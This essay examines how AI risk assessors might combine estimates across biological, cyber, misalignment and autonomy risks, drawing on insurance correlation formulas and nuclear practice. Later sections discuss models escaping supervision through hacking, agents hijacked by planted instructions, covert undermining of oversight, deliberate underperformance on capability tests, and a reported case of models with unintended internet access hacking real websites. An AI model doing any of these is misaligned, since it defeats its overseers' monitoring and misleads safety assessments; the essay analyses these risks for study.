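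*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to supply the missing link using historical cases, expert judgement and comparison with similar events. It assumes that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also enables them to plan an attack. It estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm. Dividing those deaths by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The monetary estimate works out to about $8 million per death, which is close to the figure regulators use.

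This calculation rightly counts only the difference that AI makes. Anthropic draws a related distinction between marginal risk, which its own models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that removing its own would change little, so adding up their marginal risks would understate the harm that the five models do together.

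Anthropic's August 2026 assessment estimates the risk from novel biological weapons in stages, according to thezvi. Each possible threat actor has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt. Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, the chance that somebody uses or accidentally releases the weapon is 5–20% per decade. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

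Multiplying the stages gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. About ten actors would produce the overall range, though thezvi complains that he can't tell how many actors Anthropic has in mind or how often each could try. He also thinks several inputs are too low. He finds the small chance of an attempt odd because Anthropic itself cites evidence that some states run secret weapons programmes, and he thinks past accidents make release more likely than estimated.

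An assessor who multiplies a "typical" figure for each uncertain stage will usually underestimate expected harm, because expected harm depends on the average probability, which the high values pull up. If we take the geometric middle of each range, the probability for ten actors is 1 in 1,000 per decade. If we instead treat every value within a range as equally likely, and the stages as independent, the average probability is about 1 in 260.

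Assuming greater severity widens the absolute range further. According to thezvi, Anthropic anticipates damage at least ten times that of COVID-19. If that meant 70 million deaths, the expected toll would be between 350 and 140,000 deaths a year. Even the low figure is a third of Model A's total, and the high one would far exceed every other domain in the example.

Cyber risk has more data behind it. SaferAI built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of a success. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each try ten times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The damage is $100 million a year. If AI lets each group try 15 times and raises the success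 rate to 3%, the damage rises to $225 million.

SaferAI first estimated these quantities without AI, then asked nine cybersecurity experts how they would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again. Breaking the question into steps lets two experts who disagree about the total find the step where they differ.

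However, the models treat all the quantities as independent, which they plainly are not in cybercrime. A profitable attack attracts more criminals, and victims spend more on defence as their losses mount. An expert who forecasts total damage directly can account for both effects, at least roughly, but nobody else can see how the expert did it. SaferAI hasn't tested which approach is more accurate. It has chosen a more qualitative approach for the risk that people lose control of AI systems, so it has no figures comparable to its cyber ones in the domain where the example most needs them.

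### Domains that still lack a probability or a size

Anthropic's August assessment has a formula for misalignment risk. As thezvi describes it, the risk is the total expected harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides misalignment into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each part, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs by the harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards miss.

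thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity but says that he doesn't know how to carry out the sum or use it. The claims that he lists fill in the factors with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Multiplying those phrases gives no number, and the overall answer of "low", which Axios reported as a step up from "very low", still rests on judgement. The formula is useful for finding disagreements all the same. thezvi objects to one factor in particular. If misalignment is widespread and nobody has noticed it, he argues, safeguards have probably not contained it either.

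Automated AI research lacks estimates of both probability and severity. Anthropic has no consensus on how likely the danger is, and it warns that models with dangerous goals might do "unbounded" harm, which can't be added to a total until someone sets a limit on it.

Surveys can supply a probability for every risk, but those probabilities may not be suitable for adding together. Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. Adding the 18 risks gives at least 1.8 expected catastrophes in five years. But the categories overlap, so this sum could count the same catastrophe twice. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could belong under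 both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

The survey's probabilities can't be converted into expected deaths because the answers don't show what harm each expert had in mind. An expert could call a risk catastrophic because of a million deaths or because of a $100 billion loss, which equals 10,000 deaths at $10 million a life. Saeri and colleagues present the probabilities as a summary of expert belief for setting priorities, and they are more useful for that purpose.

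### Misalignment as a multiplier

Anthropic measures sabotage by how much more likely it makes other catastrophes, which suggests a different formula. If H is the expected harm from the other domains, q is the probability of sabotage, and k is the proportion by which sabotage raises the likelihood of the other catastrophes, then

E = H(1 + qk).

Anthropic's illustration of a 50% increase corresponds to k = 0.5 with sabotage treated as certain. For Model A, the other three domains contribute about 914 expected deaths a year, so sabotage would add 457. For Model B, sabotage would add 601, because B has more biological risk to multiply. A company that made its model less useful for building weapons would also reduce the harm from sabotage.

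With a 0.09% chance of sabotage, however, the extra harm for Model A is only 0.4 deaths a year. The table gives 90 because it treats misalignment as a separate catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. The multiplier adds so little because it applies only to this year's risks. Anthropic worries mainly about later ones, such as a model that corrupts safety research and so makes its successors more dangerous. To count those, H would have to include catastrophes caused by models that don't exist yet, over however many years the damage lasts, and nobody has a good figure for that.

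A company can assign each catastrophe to the domain where it starts, as the example does, or to the domain where people die. The total is the same either way, but the company must use one method throughout, because mixing them counts some deaths twice. Suppose the biology team estimates how often attackers get past the safeguards, and includes cases in which a misaligned model has weakened them. If the misalignment team counts the same attacks, they appear in both rows. To check for this, the company can ask each team whether its estimate would fall if the model were certainly well aligned. If it would, that team's row already includes some of the misalignment risk.

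### When the average depends on the rarest events

Using 100,000 deaths for every misalignment catastrophe hides a range that could run from thousands to billions. This doesn't distort the expected harm if 100,000 is the correct average, but an average is hard to estimate reliably when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total.

A standard example is the Pareto distribution. The share of catastrophes that kill more than z people is (m/z)^α, where m is the smallest death toll that counts and α controls how quickly larger events become rarer. If α is above 1, the average death toll is αm/(α − 1). With m at 1,000 deaths, the average is 3,000 if α is 1.5, 11,000 if α is 1.1, and 101,000 if α is 1.01, while the median stays below 2,000 in all three cases. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. We could not distinguish an α of 1.1 from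 one of 1.01 using any realistic record of past disasters, yet the expected harm differs ninefold.

One reply is that no catastrophe can kill more than the roughly eight billion people alive, so the true average is finite. With that limit and α equal to 1, the average is about 16,000 deaths. But about 42% of it still comes from the one in 10,000 catastrophes that kill more than ten million people, and the limit adds no evidence about those events. A company can at least report what share of its total comes from harms larger than any on record.

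Human extinction is the extreme case. If one misalignment catastrophe in about 31,000 killed everyone and the rest killed 100,000 people each, the average would exceed 360,000 deaths and Model A would become the more dangerous model. Extinction is even worse if the assessor counts the future generations who would never live, and on some views even a tiny probability of it decides every comparison. Anthropic considers extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, according to thezvi, so an assessor who shares that view can't assume that expected deaths in the biological row would rise similarly.

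An assessor could leave extinction out of the sum and set a separate limit on its risk. Touzet and colleagues find a similar division in the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries, which all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They add that AI developers are badly placed to give such guarantees, because nobody can derive a trained system's behaviour from a design. A separate limit prevents one speculative number from dominating the total, but the company then has two findings to reconcile.

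No one can multiply a probability by a harm for an event they haven't thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from a random number of events. Insurers who use this model must know what the events look like, and no one can list them for frontier AI. Leaving an event out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

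Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting a method from terrorism insurance. An American federal programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario places a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a particular corner in Atlanta, and specifies the wind. For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. The separation is sensible because people who have just invented a vivid disaster are poor judges of its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to temper overreaction as well as complacency, because spelling out every step can show that a disaster is less plausible than it seemed. However many scenarios the teams write, they will miss some events. An explicit allowance for those events would be a guess, but a better one than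 assuming they add no expected harm.

### One large accident or many small ones

Expected harm counts one accident that kills a million people as equal to a million accidents that kill one person each. Many people and some regulators disagree with this. To keep the size of accidents visible, safety engineers plot a frequency–severity curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.

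| Deaths in one catastrophe | Model A: annual frequency | Model B: annual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or more | 0.36% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.27% | 0.14% |
| 100,000 or more | 0.18% | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 or more | 0.09% | 0.12% |

The curves cross because Model A causes more catastrophes overall, but Model B causes more of the largest ones. The two averages, 1,004 and 1,212, do not show this difference.

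A regulator can draw a limit across such a chart and reject any system whose curve rises above it. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants have used a steep limit: an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. A limit this steep counts further against Model B, because it is strictest where B's curve is higher than A's. An assessor who wants a single number could square the number of deaths before averaging, and B would then be 32% worse than A instead of 21%.

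Critics reply that this weighting makes a death count for less if it happens in a small accident. Defenders can point out that a huge catastrophe also destroys the hospitals and governments that would help the survivors. That is a good reason to estimate those later deaths and add them to the harm, but an assessor who then squares the total counts the same collapse twice.

### Adding cautious estimates to realistic ones

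Nuclear engineers routinely add risks from different sources, using a common unit that AI developers lack. For each reactor, they estimate how often fires, earthquakes and equipment failures inside the plant would each damage the core. These estimates are all frequencies per year, so they are easy to add.

The estimates aren't equally realistic, though. Engineers can use failure records for pumps and valves, but in fire studies they have often filled gaps in the data with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in these assessments, warns that the level of detail and caution can differ between hazards. It advises decision-makers to examine what drives each contribution as well as comparing the total with a limit. The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research organisation, has given similar advice.

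A nuclear plant might have estimated core-damage frequencies of 1 in 100,000 a year from internal failures, 6 in 100,000 from fires and 2 in 100,000 from earthquakes, for a total of 9 in 100,000. If a realistic estimate for fires were 2 in 100,000, the total would be 5 in 100,000. Overstating one risk distorts comparisons with the others. If worse maintenance doubled the frequency from internal failures, the cautious total would rise by 11% and the realistic one by 20%, so the pessimism about fires makes the worse maintenance look less serious. It may also lead the owners to spend money on fire protection when that money would save more lives elsewhere.

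AI assessments have the same weakness when some teams assume the higher risk whenever they are unsure, as OpenAI has at times, and others report success rates from tests. If the biologists who assessed Models A and B overstated both probabilities by the same factor, and the other teams made no error, correcting the overstatement would reverse the ranking once that factor exceeded about 3.3. The National Research Council considers errors of that size common even for well-studied hazards.

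In a 2019 paper on the meaning of risk aggregation, Bjørnsen and Aven argue that an overall picture of risk has to cover the strength of the knowledge behind each contribution as well as the numbers. A company that applied this would publish Model B's 1,212 expected deaths, say that 1,200 of them come from biology, and state whether the biologists gave their best estimate or the highest figure they couldn't rule out.

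## How insurers combine risks with correlation matrices

Total expected harm is the same whether catastrophes strike together or in separate years, but the timing matters to an insurer. A company that could survive a storm this year and a stock-market crash five years later may go bankrupt if both come at once. European law therefore requires insurers to hold enough money for a very bad year. The formula for that amount combines several kinds of risk, using an explicit assumption about how strongly they move together.

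Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, measures a bad year by value-at-risk, the loss that a company will stay within with a stated probability. That probability is 99.5% over one year, so a company should lose more than this amount only about once in 200 years. An annex to *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) contains the standard formula, which insurers use if they have no approved model of their own.

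### From five losses to one

1. The insurer sorts its risks into five modules: market risk (mostly falling investments), counterparty default (debtors who don't pay), life insurance, health insurance, and non-life insurance such as fire and motor.
2. It calculates a charge for each module, which is the loss in euros from that module alone in a 1-in-200 year. For shares, for example, the rules prescribe a fall in prices, and the insurer works out what it would lose. Modules such as market risk have several parts, which the insurer first combines in the same way as the modules themselves.
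3. It multiplies the charges for every pair of modules together, and then multiplies the result by the pair's correlation, a number for how strongly the regulator assumes that the two risks move together.
4. It adds up all these products, including each charge multiplied by itself, and takes the square root.

If SCRᵢ is the charge for module i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between modules i and j, the combined requirement is

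SCR = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ).

Suppose an insurer has charges of €100 million for market risk and €100 million for non-life insurance, with a correlation of 0.25. Working in millions, it squares each charge to get 10,000. It then multiplies the two charges together and by the correlation to get 2,500, which counts twice because the pair appears in the matrix in both orders. These add up to 25,000, whose square root is 158, so the insurer has to hold €158 million instead of €200 million. The €42 million difference is its diversification credit. The credit is based on the expectation that the two risks will seldom have their worst years together, so the same money can pay for either. The requirement would be €141 million with a correlation of 0 and €200 million with a correlation of 1.

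Five modules make ten pairs, and the directive uses only three different correlations for them:

| Correlation | Pairs of modules |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Counterparty default with non-life |
| 0.25 | Market risk with each of the other four; counterparty default with life and with health; life with health |
| 0 | Non-life with life and with health |

An insurer with a charge of €100 million in each of the five modules would need €308 million, 38% less than the €500 million sum. It then adds the full charge for operational risk, which covers failures of staff, processes and computer systems.

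According to the law firm Ashurst, the European Commission's October 2025 amendments to the rules revise the correlations inside the market-risk module, one level below this table, and should apply from 30 January 2027. PwC's *Regulatory watch Solvency II* lists the revised correlations and a new method for calculating interest-rate shocks among the main changes in the draft.

### When the formula is exact

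The square root comes from a rule about standard deviations, which measure how widely a quantity varies around its average. If two losses have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂). Insurers use 99.5% losses in place of the standard deviations. This still gives the correct total if the losses follow a joint normal distribution with an average of zero. The 99.5% loss is then 2.58 times the standard deviation for each module and for the total, so the factor cancels out.

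The formula is also exact for other elliptical distributions, a family in which equally likely combinations of losses form ellipses on a chart. CEIOPS (2010), the committee of insurance supervisors that advised the Commission on Solvency II, acknowledged that many insurance risks don't belong to this family. Losses from these risks are usually skewed, and reinsurance caps some of them. Some risks also have tail dependence, meaning their extreme losses tend to occur together even if the risks look nearly unrelated in ordinary years.

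A normal distribution can't represent tail dependence well. With a correlation of 0.25, if one module has a 1-in-200 year, the chance that the other does too is only about 3%. At any correlation below 1, this chance shrinks towards zero as the losses become more extreme.

### Losses that break it

In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002) warned against relying on correlation for risks outside the elliptical family. In their example, which Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich later repeated, two losses are independent, and each exceeds any amount x with probability 1/√x. The 99.5% loss is 40,000 for each, but about 160,000 for the two together. The formula gives 57,000 with a correlation of 0 and 80,000 with a correlation of 1. It would need a correlation of 7 to give 160,000, but correlations can't exceed 1.

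A defender of the formula can say that few insurers hold losses like these, which are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite. But the example also shows a weakness in value-at-risk itself, since the value-at-risk of the combined loss is twice the sum of the separate values-at-risk.

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out four conditions for a coherent measure of risk. One of them, subadditivity, requires that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The other three are less controversial. Doubling every loss should double the risk, adding safe cash should reduce the risk by the amount added, and a portfolio that always loses more should have the higher risk. Value-at-risk satisfies these three, but it is subadditive only for some distributions. According to Actuarial Review, these include elliptical distributions such as the normal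 distribution, which is why people used to working with normal distributions expect value-at-risk to be subadditive.

Expected shortfall is a common alternative that meets all four conditions. At the 99.5% level, it is the average loss over the worst 0.5% of years, so it reflects how bad those years are, while value-at-risk is only the loss at which they begin.

The formula can also fail for much less extreme losses. Pfeifer and Strassburger, in *Solvency II*, tested it on losses with a fixed maximum, such as those on a policy that pays no more than the sum insured. In their simplest case, two independent losses are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The charge for each, measured from the average loss, is 0.495. The formula combines the two charges into 0.70, but the correct combined charge is 0.90, so the insurer would hold 22% too little capital.

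The formula erred in both directions when losses were skewed. When losses were usually close to their maximum, its result was up to 25% too low. When they were usually small and only occasionally large, as we might expect of accidents, it was 8% too low in one case and 4% too high in another. The largest overestimate, 11%, came from combining two losses with opposite skews.

Pfeifer and Strassburger also constructed pairs of losses that were uncorrelated but not independent. The formula gave 0.70 for every pair, while the true figures ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. The correlation therefore didn't contain the information an insurer would need.

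They concluded that the only reasonable setting for all purposes is a correlation of 1, which means adding up the charges. This was sufficient in every case they considered, but it can be expensive, overshooting by 10% in the simplest case and by 48% in one with mostly small losses. They suggested allowing the square-root formula only for types of loss where large errors don't typically occur.

### How the supervisors answered

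CEIOPS cited both critiques and accepted much of them. In response, it stopped requiring the numbers in the table to be statistical correlations. It said supervisors should choose whichever numbers bring the formula's result closest to the true 99.5% loss.

In one example, reinsurance caps two independent losses at 0.2 each. The true combined figure is about 0.34, but the correlation-matrix formula gives 0.28 if the correlation is set to 0. Setting it to 0.445 gives the right answer, even though the losses are independent. With a cap of 0.3, the correlation needed would be negative. Calculated the same way, the correlation needed for Pfeifer and Strassburger's simplest case is 0.65.

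This deals with the objection that ordinary correlation is the wrong quantity, but it appears circular, because supervisors need to know the true combined loss to choose the number, and they wanted the formula in order to find that loss. They can avoid this by calculating the combined loss once for a typical insurer and using the resulting number for the rest. CEIOPS admitted that the right number probably differs between insurers, because they hold different investments and buy different protection.

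CEIOPS had some data for market risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, when a world share index fell 40% and American house prices fell 19%, it proposed higher correlations between the different market risks. Insurers and other respondents to its consultation objected that a single crisis was a poor basis for the numbers. CEIOPS then tested its proposal on a model of a typical European insurer, using 12 years of data, the longest period it had for all the main risks. The data implied a diversification credit of 17.3%, compared with 16% under the proposed correlations.

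Those figures are close, but 12 years is a short period for finding a 1-in-200-year loss, and the result depends heavily on how unusual 2008 was. CEIOPS also examined pairs of risks, concentrating on periods of bad results for both. It recommended a correlation of 0.75 between share-price risk and the risk from credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. An earlier trial of the rules had used 0.25. Spreads had jumped sharply only twice in those 12 years, so the new figure is based largely on two episodes.

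CEIOPS used data on interest rates and share prices from 1970 onwards and found a clear link when both fell, but much less evidence about what happens to shares when rates rise. It proposed a correlation of 0.5 for insurers that lose from falling rates and 0 for those that lose from rising rates. A minority of its members wanted to keep the correlation at 0 for all insurers, because the evidence was incomplete and the change would be expensive.

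CEIOPS had no suitable data for life insurance, so it relied on expert opinion. Early deaths cost an insurer money on life policies, and long lives cost it money on pensions, so the two risks partly offset each other. But different people hold the two kinds of policy, so CEIOPS set the correlation at −0.25 instead of −1. It raised the correlation between catastrophes and several other life risks from 0 to 0.25, reasoning that a pandemic or nuclear explosion would also affect disability claims and expenses. For one type of health insurance, it copied the table of life insurance correlations because it saw no sign that the correlations were very different.

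All the correlations in these tables are multiples of 0.25, which is about as much precision as the evidence could support. Even so, CEIOPS estimated that its changes to the correlations would raise the basic capital requirement by 21% on average, with the charges for the individual risks unchanged.

EIOPA, the committee's successor, restated the problem in *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014). It lists the assumption that linear correlation fully captures the dependence between risks, but concedes that linear correlations are inappropriate in many circumstances. Insurers must assess whether their own risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions and report the result to their supervisor. This is a sensible safeguard, but it relies on insurers knowing how their extreme losses depend on each other. Bürgi, Dacorogna and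 Iles explain in *Risk aggregation, dependence structure and diversification benefit* (2008) that companies hold too little capital if they ignore the dependence between extreme events, but that this dependence is hard to measure because such events are rare.

### A fault that better numbers cannot fix

Insurers use one set of correlation matrices to combine the risks within each module, then another matrix to combine the modules. *Multi-Level Risk Aggregation* (Filipović, 2008) showed that the correlations at the two levels are usually inconsistent with each other.

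In his example, one module contains two uncorrelated risks, and the module has a correlation of 0.4 with a second module. Three insurers hold the two risks in different ratios: 3 to 4, 1 to 1, and 1 to 2. The 0.4 correlation is right for both of the first two insurers only if the individual risks have correlations of 0.26 and 0.30 with the second module. Those correlations should also apply to the third insurer, since they describe the risks, but they give its module a correlation of 0.39, not 0.4.

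That discrepancy is tiny, but it is larger for less diversified insurers. For an insurer that holds only the first risk, the correct figure would be 0.26, but the formula would still use 0.4. Filipović proved that a single correlation between modules can be right for every possible insurer only if it is zero, or if all the risks within each module are perfectly correlated. Otherwise, the totals of two insurers are not strictly comparable.

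AI risk domains also have parts. Biological risk, for example, includes beginners making known weapons and expert teams developing new ones, and these may have quite different links to cyber risk. If so, a single correlation between biological and cyber risk would be wrong for some AI models, even if researchers had measured both links perfectly.

### Trying the formula on Models A and B

To apply the formula to AI, a company needs a charge for each domain. Suppose it sets the charges in proportion to the annual probabilities and uses the same correlation for every pair of domains. Model A then has a charge of 9 in every domain, and Model B has 12 for biology and 1 for each of the others.

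| Correlation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12.1 |
| 0.25 | 23.8 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 36 | 15 |

Model A's lowest score is higher than Model B's highest, so the company could rank Model A as riskier without knowing the correlation. But without it, the company couldn't say how large the risk is, because Model A's score doubles between the first row and the last.

The formula reduces the total more when risks are spread evenly. With a correlation of 0.25, Model A's score is 34% below the sum of its charges, while Model B's is only 14% below. The reduction also grows when assessors divide the same risks into more categories. With zero correlation, splitting each of Model A's four domains into two equal parts would lower its score from 18 to 12.7, although the model would be just as dangerous. Splitting any domain lowers the square-root score unless the parts are perfectly correlated,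 whereas under the worst-domain rule, a split can lower the overall verdict only if it divides the worst domain.

These charges reflect how likely a catastrophe is, not how many people it would kill. If the company used expected deaths instead, Model A would score between 905 and 1,004 and Model B between 1,200 and 1,212, depending on the correlation. Model B would then look riskier at every correlation from 0 to 1, so in this example the choice of charges decides the ranking.

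### Why both models really score zero

Neither set of charges follows the insurers' definition, which requires the loss in a 1-in-200 year, or the 99.5th percentile of annual losses. Model A has a 0.09% chance of a biological catastrophe, so at least 99.9% of years pass without one and its 99.5th-percentile loss in biology is zero deaths. The same is true of every other domain in both models, and combining four zeros gives zero whatever the correlations are.

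This result is correct. Model A's chance of any catastrophe in a year is at most 0.36%, however its domains depend on each other. That is below 0.5%, so the 99.5% loss for the whole model is zero. A model with a 0.4% chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would get the same score. This matters less for insurers, because their 1-in-200-year losses are normally well above zero, and a company that loses more than its capital goes bankrupt whether the shortfall is small or large. For AI risk, most of what we want to know concerns losses beyond the 99.5% point, which value-at-risk does not measure.

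A company could choose a stricter confidence level, but then the overall judgment would depend on which level it chose. The table assumes that no two catastrophes happen in the same year.

| Confidence level | Model A: deaths | Model B: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.8% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99.95% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Model A is worse at the 99.8% confidence level, Model B is ten times worse at 99.9%, and the two are equal at 99.95%. The models are the same in each comparison, but the ranking changes because each confidence level reflects only one point on the frequency–severity curve.

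Subadditivity fails here too. Suppose a company runs two models like Model A, and their catastrophes all fall in different years. A regulator who checked each model separately would find a 99.5% loss of zero. Together, though, the models have a 0.72% chance of a catastrophe each year, and their combined 99.5% loss is 10,000 deaths. That figure would stay the same if the pandemics killed ten million people each instead of one million.

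Expected shortfall does reflect these catastrophes. All of them fall within the worst 0.5% of years, so the average loss over those years is the expected annual harm divided by 0.005, or about 201,000 deaths for Model A and 242,000 for Model B. Model B is 21% worse, the same gap as under expected harm, because dividing by 0.005 multiplies both totals by 200.

The shortfalls of the four domains also add up exactly to the shortfall of the whole model, provided that two catastrophes in the same year do the same total damage as they would in separate years. The correlation between domains makes no difference, so there is no diversification credit even if they are independent. Insurers get a credit because moderately bad results in one line of business often coincide with good results in another. A model whose only possible outcomes are no harm and catastrophe has no moderately bad results for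 good ones to offset.

### What an AI company would need before claiming a credit

Insurers can express every charge in euros because their policies and investments already have prices. An AI company would first have to make the difficult decision of how to weigh deaths, money and lost human control against one another.

It would also need a record of losses. CEIOPS had 12 years of market data and still disagreed internally about one of the main correlations. No AI domain has had even one year with a catastrophe as large as the one in the example, so a company would have to choose its numbers as the life insurance experts did, by reasoning about what might happen. Those experts knew a great deal about deaths, pensions and disability claims, but nobody has comparable experience with misaligned models.

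The numbers would be hard to choose sensibly even with better experts, because correlations are unintuitive for rare events. If two catastrophes each have a 0.09% annual chance, even a modest-sounding correlation of 0.25 means that when one happens, there is about a one in four chance that the other happens in the same year. Some values are also impossible. For Model B, biological catastrophes are 12 times as likely as cyber ones, so an expert who entered a correlation of 0.5 between them would be wrong. The true correlation can't exceed about 0.29, even if every cyber catastrophe comes with a biological one.

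A diversification credit requires evidence that bad outcomes seldom coincide. In the 2008 crisis, risks that had looked largely separate moved together, and AI risks may do the same if they share causes, such as the theft of a model's weights. But even good evidence of independence might not justify a credit. An insurer can hold less capital because the same euro can pay for either a storm or a stock-market crash. An AI developer has no reserve that could undo either a pandemic or a cyberattack. The formula also gives Model A its lowest score when the correlation is zero, even though independence brings the model's chance of at least one catastrophe close to its upper limit of 0.36%.

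EIOPA leaves some risks out of the standard formula because the data are too scarce for a reliable calibration, and expects insurers to deal with certain others by monitoring and disclosing them. The data on all four AI domains would also be too scarce. A company that still wants a combined score can follow Pfeifer and Strassburger's advice and add up the charges, which at least avoids claiming a diversification credit without evidence.

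## How the four AI risk domains depend on one another

There are several reasons to expect bad outcomes in the four AI risk domains to coincide. The theft of a model could make it more dangerous in every domain, skill in one domain could enable harm in another, and several teams could have relied on the same safeguard or the same mistaken belief.

### Stolen weights and escaped models

A common cause is a single event or mistaken assumption that raises the risk in several domains at once. The clearest example is the theft of a model's weights. A developer can block questions about pathogens, watch for hacking campaigns and close abusers' accounts only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. A thief could run the same weights without these safeguards, leave the model to work alone for weeks, and never check whether it had aims of its own.

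Theft of a model would raise the risk more in some domains than in others. A thief gains little biological ability from a model rated low for biology because it knows little biology, but gets the full ability if the rating is low only because a filter blocks the model's answers. Two models with identical ratings can therefore differ greatly in how much risk their theft would add.

Anthropic designed its current protections against model theft to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or the best-equipped state attackers, whom Anthropic believes no frontier developer could currently stop. The company also expects theft to become more tempting as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder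 to copy from their answers. Safeguards that reduce misuse can therefore make theft, the common cause, more likely.

In a cascade, an ability or event in one domain makes harm in another more likely. For example, a model that is good at hacking could escape its developer's supervision and keep running elsewhere, so cyber capability makes unauthorised autonomous operation easier. The effect runs from cyber capability to autonomy, so weakening the model's hacking skills would make an escape less likely, but better supervision of escaped models, if it were possible, would not reduce those skills.

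Anthropic considered a cascade from cyber to biology, in which someone hijacks an AI agent exempt from the biological filters by planting instructions in material the agent reads. It rated serious help with a weapon by this route as extremely unlikely. It argued that criminals could already make money by hijacking agents for free computing, yet no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is decent evidence about past attackers but weaker evidence about the attackers in a cascade, who would have a better hacking model than anyone had before.

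### When one safeguard protects several domains

Anthropic plans to keep users' data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a single request may look harmless even when it is part of a hacking campaign or work on a biological weapon. If analysts lost those records, they would miss both. Unlike a theft, the loss would harm nobody on the day it happened and might go unnoticed for months.

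Something similar did happen within a single domain. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic let contractors who rate its models' answers use the models without the filters that block dangerous biology. The gap affected about 50,000 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called a disclosure about biological and chemical weapons the most serious part of the August assessment, ahead of the higher misalignment rating that led most of the coverage. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had. It flagged 62 that did not come from testers deliberately probing the models, and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

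An assessor who treated the filter and the log as independent protections would have multiplied two small probabilities of failure and got a tiny one. The probability that both would fail was actually the probability that somebody would choose the wrong setting. Assessors can make the same mistake across domains whenever two teams both rely on a monitoring system that neither runs.

### One claim that supports many others

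Thefts, cascades and failed safeguards make models more dangerous. An error in the evidence does not change the models, but it means the assessors have been wrong about several domains all along.

Much of Anthropic's August verdict on misalignment depends on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without being detected. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, partly because it would have noticed it in earlier models. It also argues that its monitors would probably stop a model that misbehaves only in particular situations, because the model would need several attempts and the monitors would catch at least one. Neither argument works if a model can misbehave undetected. Anthropic concedes, as thezvi notes, that many of its other claims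 fail if the one about covert capabilities is false, and that it worries it may have misjudged those capabilities.

Anthropic's evidence that its models lack strong covert capabilities is that they do badly when tested on reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they do. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now. But he objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise these tests, in which case the results would not reveal those capabilities. He also points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. That lapse weakens any argument that Anthropic would have noticed a problem, though it doesn't show that the models hid anything.

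The assumption predates the August assessment. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model was unable to undermine the assessment of its alignment. In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Mythos Preview's deception capabilities rose to "the level of invalidating our evidence". The three reassuring assessments are closer to one confirmation than to three, since they would all be wrong for the same reason.

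### Why the doubt reaches biology and cyber

Anthropic makes the claim about covert capabilities in its chapter on misalignment, but the biology and cyber teams also need it. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill either couldn't do the task or didn't try. To conclude that the model couldn't do it, the teams must assume that it tried, which is an assumption about the model's aims. Deliberate underperformance can only make a model look safer than it is, because a success still proves the skill.

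Suppose the biologists start with a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and their test reveals the ability in 95% of cases if the model has it and tries. If the test doesn't reveal the ability, the chance drops to about 2%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model would hide the ability, the same result lowers the chance only to about 4%. If the model were certain to hide the ability, the chance would stay at 30%, because the result would be the same whether or not the model had it.

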